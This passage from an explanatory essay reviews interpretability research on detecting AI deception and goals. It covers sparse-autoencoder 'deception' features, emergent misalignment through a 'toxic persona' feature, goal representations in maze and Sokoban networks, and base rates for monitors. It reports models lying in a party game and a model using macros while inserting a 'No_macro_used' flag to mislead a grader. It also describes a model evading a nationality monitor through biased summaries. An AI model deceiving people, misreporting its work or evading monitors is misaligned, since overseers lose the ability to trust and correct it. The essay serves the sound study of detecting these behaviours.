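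The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the verbaliser's explanation, converted the edit into a direction, and added it at one token of the system prompt. This made odd answers more common, and a random direction had a smaller effect. Because the edit changed what the model would be rewarded for rather than which number to write, the result suggests that the model's choice depended on its representation of the reward. But the behaviour changed with the size of the reward and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

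### Lies during which deception features were inactive

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked whether features labeled with deception are active when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which players have secret loyalties. Each model read the rules and an invented record of earlier rounds, in which it was the hidden leader of one faction. Other players then demanded to know which side it was on. The model would probably lose if it told the truth, and nobody enforced the rule against lying.

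All 38 models lied at least once. The study ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, and Grok 3 lied in just two of ten.

The researchers examined the lies with Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Features with labels like "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most examples. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active.

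They then steered Llama 3.3 70B in a version of the game about snails and slugs, trying more than 100 features, most with labels related to deception, lying, identity or concealment. Turning the deception features all the way down did not stop the model from lying about its faction. Steering did work for a concrete topic, since adjusting features for bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

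The study's evidence supports the conclusion that these labels did not lead the researchers to features that detect or control this kind of lie, which is narrower than the claim in its full title that current safety tools "are blind". A player who lies about its role writes something like "I am a Liberal", which is not about deception. If the features were labelled for responding to texts about betrayal and fraud, they would probably not respond to that sentence. The rules do mention deception, introducing a game of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections", so a feature that became active while the model read them would not have been evidence of lying.

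The failure of steering is harder to interpret. Turning down one feature may have little effect if others do the same job, as with the two hemispheres of a mouse's premotor cortex. Suppressing three features together occasionally stopped the lies but also made the model's text much less coherent. In one exception, turning up a feature labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts it otherwise answered truthfully. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that they may have turned off a feature for strategic deception without recognising it, because such features could be closely tied to playing the game. They had no computing budget and describe their findings as preliminary.

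In a second experiment that seemed more promising, the researchers gave a model 149 prompts in which it acted as a trader and could make an illegal trade using inside information. They compared the activity of all features, regardless of label, when the model made the trade and when it refused, and the two groups separated clearly. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data". Text that contains a trade order might activate these features more than text that leads to a refusal, even without any deception. The experiment also did not compare lying with telling the truth.

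### Why deception detectors are hard to evaluate

The models in the party game had instructions to play "ruthlessly to win", so their lies may not have been deception in the sense that worries developers. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that doubts like this make it hard to evaluate any deception detector, a method for predicting when a model is being deceptive. Researchers need to know how often a detector raises an alarm in deceptive cases and how often in honest ones. Poldrack needed the same two rates for Broca's area and could look up whether a study concerned language, but there is no agreed collection of deceptive and honest cases.

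Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They contrast it with simpler kinds, such as an opossum playing dead when it feels threatened, without considering what the predator will believe. A poker player bluffs strategically, based on what the opponent will believe, and would act differently against another opponent. To tell whether a model's deception is strategic, researchers have to vary what its audience believes and see whether the model adapts.

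One example is a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. This could be a plan to get past the monitor or a habit that training had reinforced, and the summaries would look the same either way.

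Role-play causes a different difficulty. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks whether there has been a breach at the facility it guards. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer ones generally answered no. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them when asked who the probable author was.

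A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and had great difficulty getting it to abandon this identity. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini once it was told that it could stop role-playing.

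Smith and colleagues consider several ways round these problems. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intention, but they would still need to know what the model believes. They could also use as evidence the reasoning that many models write before answering. In the party game, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that since the system could not verify its answer, "you can lie". Smith and colleagues regard such evidence as sound for current models, but a detector tested only on written plans might miss a model that deceives without writing its plan down.

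Actions may be better evidence than words, because a person's actions can contradict what they say. A chatbot takes few actions, so Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that carry out tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe such a case in Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. The model had to complete a programming task without macros, a kind of shortcut, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to "True". The verbaliser's explanations described this as a way to mislead a presumed grader. The code itself contradicts the claim, so the evidence of misreporting does not depend on the explanations. They are needed only to identify the motive, and the model could also have added the variable out of a habit of adding whatever tends to score well.

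Smith and colleagues don't claim that deception detectors cannot work. A detector trained on simple lies might also recognise strategic ones, but researchers could not demonstrate this without agreed examples of strategic lies. Some uses don't require this. For example, a company that wants to catch false statements to its customers can test a detector on such statements without determining what caused them.

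### A "toxic persona" that works in both directions

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started from misbehaviour that they could produce at will. Further training on insecure code, or on bad advice in one field, leads OpenAI's GPT-4o to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery.

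To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared the model's activity on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and steered GPT-4o with each. They kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers while making no more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent.

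They interpreted the features only after selecting them for their effects on misalignment. One that stood out for its effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts meant to get round a model's safety training by giving it a role to play. They called it the "toxic persona" feature. A poor label would not undermine the finding that the feature influences malicious answers, because the selection did not depend on the label.

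Turning up the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Damage to the model could explain the first result, but it is a much less likely explanation for the second. The effects were also specific to the feature. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors.

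This feature is active when the model reads a villain's words, and turning it up makes the model write like a villain. The steering result largely resolves whether the feature only tracks what the model reads or also affects what it writes.

The feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, partly because Wang and colleagues had looked for features that were more active in misaligned models. A better test used training data that mixed good and bad examples. When 5 per cent of the examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the models still gave no malicious answers on the test questions. Malicious answers appeared when the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. An observer who relied on the label might have called the models below these levels toxic, which would have been a useful warning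 about the training data but an inaccurate description of the models' answers.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the work to four openly available models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the models learn such characters from ordinary text and that later training makes the characters more prominent.

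These results do not show that the models pursue harm as a goal. The test questions mostly call for a single answer, so they cannot show whether a model would keep working towards harm and change its approach when obstructed. Wang and colleagues also call their case relatively straightforward, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could easily reproduce it, and could compare the model before and after brief training.

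### Redirecting a network through a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tests more directly whether part of a network represents a goal. It studies a much smaller network, with 3.5 million parameters, that moves through mazes to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

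Mini and colleagues first examined the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them. The researchers could predict its choice with 82 per cent accuracy from three distances, including the distance from the point of divergence to the cheese. They concluded that the network had more than one goal and that the circumstances influenced which one it pursued.

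They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of units that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the strongly active units marked the position of the cheese.

If these channels represent the position of the cheese, replacing their activity with activity from another maze should change the network's behaviour mainly when the cheese is in a different place in that maze. The researchers tried this in 200 mazes and looked at the network's preferred move where the routes diverged. The move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese had been in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it had been in the same place. The changes in the same-place cases suggest that the channels also carry other information.

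In one test, the researchers set just one of the layer's 32,768 units to a high value. The network then often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. Some places were harder to reach, particularly those far from the path to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

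Turning a feature up or down tests only whether some behaviour increases or decreases. In the maze experiment, the researchers could predict a different destination for each edit, and the network had to find its own route there. A comparable experiment on deception would identify the state that represents the false belief a model is trying to produce, replace it with one that represents a different false belief, and test whether the model tried to produce that belief instead.

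Even in the maze, the edits may have changed where the network represented the cheese without changing its tendency to approach cheese. Mini and colleagues measured the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the network less likely to go to the cheese, often as if it could not see the cheese, but adding it did not make the network more likely to go there. On this interpretation, the 11 channels carry the target's location, and the goal of reaching it depends on how the rest of the network uses that information.

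## From an active feature to a pursued goal: the steps and a test for each

In the maze network, a state that marked the position of the cheese was separate from the tendency to go there. The observer in the accounts example does not make this kind of distinction when they conclude from an active "deception" feature that the model is trying to deceive the person who asked. That conclusion depends on five claims.

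1. The label is right. The feature responds to deception, and not merely to words or topics that often go with it.
2. The activity is selective. The feature is active so much more often when the model deceives than when it does not that an active feature makes deception likely.
3. The model uses the state. Its answer would come out differently without it.
4. The state is a target. It represents an outcome that the model works towards, and does not just describe the text or the reader.
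5. The pursuit persists. When circumstances change, the model reaches the same outcome by other means.

Each claim can be false even if the ones before it are true. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. If any claim is false, the argument fails, but the model may still deceive someone while its "deception" feature is inactive, as the models in the party game did.

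### Checking the label

Labels go wrong when the label writer sees only texts in which two things occur together. Researchers can expose the error by writing texts that contain one without the other. For "deception", these would include a lie in everyday words and an honest text full of words such as "fraud" and "betrayal". The feature for "coff" failed a test of this kind. The test also needs a positive control, which the study of reasoning features lacked.

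A correctly labeled feature may still appear active when it should not. A sparse autoencoder estimates which features are active in one quick calculation, without searching for the smallest set of features that would reproduce the activity. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), this estimate is furthest from the best answer when features are correlated or when one concept includes another. Deception, secrecy and fraud are related in both ways, so an autoencoder might activate "deception" where a slower search would activate "secrecy", even if it reproduces the activity almost perfectly. Researchers can run a slower search on the same activity and check whether the feature is still active.

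### Counting the false alarms

Suppose researchers collect answers they know to be deceptive or honest, and find the feature active in 60 per cent of the deceptive answers and 3 per cent of the honest ones. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The Bayes factor is 20, which counts as strong evidence and is far higher than any figure for Broca's area. But the probability that an answer is deceptive when the feature is active also depends on how often the model deceives. The table shows the result for 100,000 answers at two base rates.

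| | One answer in 1,000 is deceptive | One answer in 10 is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 100 | 10,000 |
| Deceptive answers with the feature active | 60 | 6,000 |
| Honest answers | 99,900 | 90,000 |
| Honest answers with the feature active | 2,997 | 2,700 |
| Share of active cases that are deceptive | 2% | 69% |

Applying the 69 per cent from a test to ordinary use would be a mistake. Auditors often test a model on prompts that tempt it to deceive, so deceptive answers are probably much more common in the test than when customers use the model.

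If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, researchers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 3 per cent of honest answers to 0.06 per cent before an active feature meant deception half the time. A rate that low is hard even to measure. A feature that stays inactive on 1,000 honest answers may still have a false-alarm rate of about 0.3 per cent, and at that rate an active feature would mean deception only one time in six.

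A company may still want to monitor a feature that mostly raises false alarms. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) considers a model that drafts replies to customers, and assumes that a mistake costs $50 if it reaches the customer and an unnecessary check costs $0.42. At those prices, checking all 3,057 active cases in the first column would cost about $1,300, and catching the 60 deceptive answers would save $3,000. The company would gain even though 98 per cent of the answers it checked were honest. The active feature would justify checking the answer about the accounts, but not concluding that the model is deceiving anyone.

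### Testing whether the model uses the state

A feature can distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones even if nothing else in the model depends on it. To test whether the model uses the feature, researchers have to ablate or patch it, compare the effect with that of the same intervention on a random direction, and allow for self-repair, in which other components compensate for the change.

Munigety gives an example in which a feature's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it. GPT-2 had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. In a small autoencoder, each of 16 names had at least one feature that was much more active when that name was the right answer than when it was the name to avoid. Ablating one of these features weakened the model's preference for the right name, but when Munigety ablated fifteen of them at once, the model still chose correctly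 on 98 per cent of the prompts.

Among the ten features that Munigety compared, the two most selective had the two smallest effects when ablated. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, which isn't statistically significant by the usual threshold with so few features. Rephrasing the sentences gave a clearer result. The features were nearly as active as before, but the average effect of ablating them fell by more than half. An intervention that succeeds on one set of prompts therefore doesn't show that the model uses the feature as much on other prompts.

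*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which studied a model moving through a grid, found a similar gap. A probe could roughly locate the target from the model's activity just before it began to reason. But replacing that activity, one layer at a time, with activity from a grid where the target or the model was somewhere else had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced all the layers at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about which internal state the model relies on.

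### Telling a target from a description

Even if the model uses the state, the state may be a description rather than a goal, because descriptions affect behaviour too. A person who believes a bridge is closed takes another road, but has no goal of closing the bridge.

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. *Ontology and Cognitive Outcomes* (2020), which draws on Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle, explains the difference by asking where the fault lies when a mental state and the world disagree. If a door is open and someone believes it is shut, the belief is at fault and ought to change. If the person instead wants the door shut, nothing is wrong with the desire, and the person gets up and shuts the door.

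A thermostat has a reading, which tracks the room's temperature, and a setting, which is its target. Suppose the room is at 18 degrees and the thermostat is set to 20. If someone forces the reading up to 22, the heater switches off and the room gets colder. If someone raises the setting to 22, the heater runs until the room reaches 22. Both changes affect the heater, so an effect on behaviour alone can't show which state is the target. The room's final temperature can, because it matches the new setting but not the false reading.

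Beliefs and desires also depend on each other for their effects. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of both. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. A single action is therefore consistent with many combinations of belief and desire. A model that leaves a loss out of its answer may know about the loss and want to hide it, or it may want to give a complete answer and believe there was no loss. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change either the belief or the desire and hold the other fixed.

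Suppose researchers find a state in the model that represents the reader thinking the company made a profit, and they replace it with one that represents the reader thinking it broke even. The results should depend on the kind of state.

| Test | If the state describes what the reader thinks | If the state is the belief that the model aims to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model, after the swap, what the reader thinks now | Its answer changes to "broke even" | Its answer stays the same |
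| Let the model continue its answer after the swap | It responds to a reader who thinks the company broke even, for instance by correcting the mistake | It writes things that would lead the reader to think the company broke even |
| Without a swap, tell the model that the reader has seen the real figures | The state changes to match | The state stays the same for as long as the model has a chance of changing the reader's mind |

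A real model may not keep the two kinds of state so neatly apart, and the swap might disturb both.

Editing one cheese-tracking channel to mark a new place could send the maze network there, but the channel might either describe where the cheese is or be a target. Mini and colleagues found some evidence for the first. When they copied in activity from a maze where the cheese was far from the top right corner, the network ignored it, much as it often ignored real cheese. To test this further, one could train a copy of the network to avoid cheese, check that the same channels still tracked it, and repeat the edit. The copy should then move away from the marked place if the channel describes where the cheese is, and towards it if the channel is a target.

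The best evidence of a state that the world comes to fit is from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error. They trained simple probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes predicted this much better from the network's activity than from the board itself, so the network had already worked out much of the answer. The decoded plans also changed as the network computed. In one level, the network first represented a short, impossible route and then replaced it with a longer one.

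Bush and colleagues then edited these representations, and the agent carried out the edited plan. Editing a mere prediction of the agent's moves would not have changed them, so the representations work more like an intention. But a plan is only a means to a goal, and the edits did not change the agent's goal of getting the boxes onto the targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of a Sokoban network, still describes identifying a model's goal as a hope for future work.

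### Changing the circumstances

Different goals can produce the same behaviour when conditions don't change. During the maze network's training, for example, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" predicted almost the same moves. An observer who hasn't varied the conditions may mistake a habit for a goal or attribute the wrong goal.

A test of persistence should block the system's usual means to see whether it finds another, and remove the reason for acting to see whether it stops. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* did both. When a locked door blocked the way to the target, the model fetched the key and opened the door every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. From the locked-door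 test alone, one would have concluded that the model went for the key only to reach the target. The researchers suggest that it had also learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

A system can also have a goal and fail to reach it. The same model made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids, so the researchers compared its moves with the map of the grid they had decoded from its activity. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the decoded map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than from the lack of a goal. Some of the matches must be due to chance, though, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is correct.

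To test for deception, the researchers might let the user discover the missing loss halfway through the conversation. A model that left it out from habit or by mistake would probably acknowledge it, while one that aimed to hide it might dispute the figure, call it a one-off or change the subject. If the model used several such methods to keep the user from learning about the loss, and stopped when the user clearly knew everything, that would be much stronger evidence of a goal than any number of omissions in similar conversations.

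### What published standards require

Researchers have proposed several standards for claims about the inside of a network. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, take theirs from brain research and cite Poldrack's 2006 paper. They want explanations at four levels: what the system does and why, the steps by which it does it, the basic operations behind those steps, and the parts of the network that carry them out. Many researchers stop once they have found a part that matters. Vilas and colleagues give the example of a model's memory for facts, where researchers had located layers that carry factual information, but changing those layers did not edit the facts as expected.

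They also ask for severe tests, which a wrong explanation would be likely to fail. Before trusting a method, a researcher should check how likely it is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent, for instance by trying it on a system whose design is known.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. Its example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request.

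- If activity in a layer predicts refusal, researchers may say only that they can decode refusal from that layer.
- If changing the activity makes the model refuse, they may say that the change has this effect under the conditions they tested. They may not say that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal.
- A claim about a single case, that the model would have refused this particular request if its activity had been different, requires still stronger evidence.

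Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. This pilot study relied on giving a strict causal meaning to verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely.

Munigety proposes five stages: decide in advance what will count as a detection, extract features, intervene on them, test them under changed conditions, and measure error rates and costs in use. This is the only one of the four standards that deals with base rates. But Munigety worked alone and demonstrated the method on one small, old model and one task. The calibration test for monitoring was also easy. The features separated prompts in which a name was the right answer from prompts that did not contain the name, so a feature that merely responded to the name would have passed.

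Hu and colleagues offer five principles and warn that every result depends on how researchers measure it. One principle is that the choice of unit is itself a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task details from a population of neurons after excluding the cells that responded selectively to those details. Finding a selective neuron or feature therefore doesn't show that it is the right unit for explaining the behaviour.

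The table compares what the four standards ask for at each step of the observer's argument.

| Claim | Vilas and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues | Munigety | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is right | Predictions that would not hold for an untrained network | Evidence that rules out rival descriptions | Criteria set before seeing the data | The unit treated as a hypothesis |
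| The activity is selective | Base rates not covered | Base rates not covered | Error rates, base rates and costs | Base rates not covered |
| The model uses the state | Intervention, with an account of each step | Intervention | Ablation and patching | Removing or changing the information |
| The state is a target | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The pursuit persists | Same mechanism across inputs and models | Same effect on new kinds of input | Same feature and effect after rewording | Same organisation across conditions |

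All four agree that a label is only a hypothesis and that claims about causes require interventions. They disagree about how much explanation is enough. Munigety is satisfied with a monitor whose errors and costs are known, while Vilas and colleagues want an account of the whole mechanism. Neel Nanda and others have defended a position close to Munigety's, that researchers should judge methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task carries over to others only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on others.

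The standards do not require researchers to find out whether a state is a description or a target. Their tests under changed conditions check whether a mechanism, feature or effect stays the same, which is a different question from persistence. In goal pursuit, the outcome stays the same while the means vary, and the internal parts may vary with them. A model that first leaves out a figure and later changes the subject may use different features each time, so by these standards its features would look unreliable just when it was pursuing a goal most flexibly. By contrast, a feature for the word "fraud" could pass all these stability tests.

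Vilas and colleagues come closest to including goals, since their top level covers what a system does and why. But by "why" they mean the conditions that shaped the function, such as users who expect true answers, and a model could have a goal that nobody intended.

### Brains and networks as objects of study

Vilas and colleagues think the two fields differ mainly in what they study, because brains are opaque and networks are much more accessible. Sharkey and colleagues likewise think artificial networks allow a degree of access and control that is impossible in living things. Researchers can also run many more trials on networks. The study of swing voters had 20 participants, whereas researchers could measure a feature's false-alarm rate on 100,000 ordinary answers from a language model.

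The range of possible experiments matters as well as their number. Joshi and colleagues compare a network's states to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Researchers can find only the differences their tools reveal, and they have many more tools for networks than for brains.

Researchers can rerun a prompt with the same random choices and change a single internal state, which nobody can do with a moment in a person's life. This exact replay might even settle whether a particular answer would have been different had that state been different. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, because the result depends on what else is held fixed. For example, if later layers compensate for a missing feature, the model may give the same answer even though the feature contributed to the original one.

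The main argument against the analogy is that a neuron exists before anyone analyses it, whereas a feature exists because someone trained an autoencoder of a certain size, with a certain penalty, on certain texts. The feature's label usually comes from another model.

Errors at one stage can therefore affect the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a loop in which the choice of texts biases the features, people read too much into the labels, weak checks allow strong claims, and those claims influence the choice of texts for the next study. It adds that no general theorem shows the features to be a unique and complete account of what a model represents.

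Human concepts may also fit a network poorly. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned a form of addition by combining waves, whereas a person would probably have carried digits. They also mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the people holding them.

Neuroscience has similar problems, since BrainMap's headings and Neurosynth's words are human labels too, and a voxel is a cube the scanner imposes on the tissue. But a pain researcher can heat a participant's skin and ask whether it hurts, and neither the heat nor the answer depends on the database. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda found no comparable way to establish that a language model is being strategically deceptive. Researchers can swap states and change circumstances far more easily in a network than in a brain. But until they have answers they know are deceptive, they can't measure the 60 per cent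 or the 3 per cent in the invented example.
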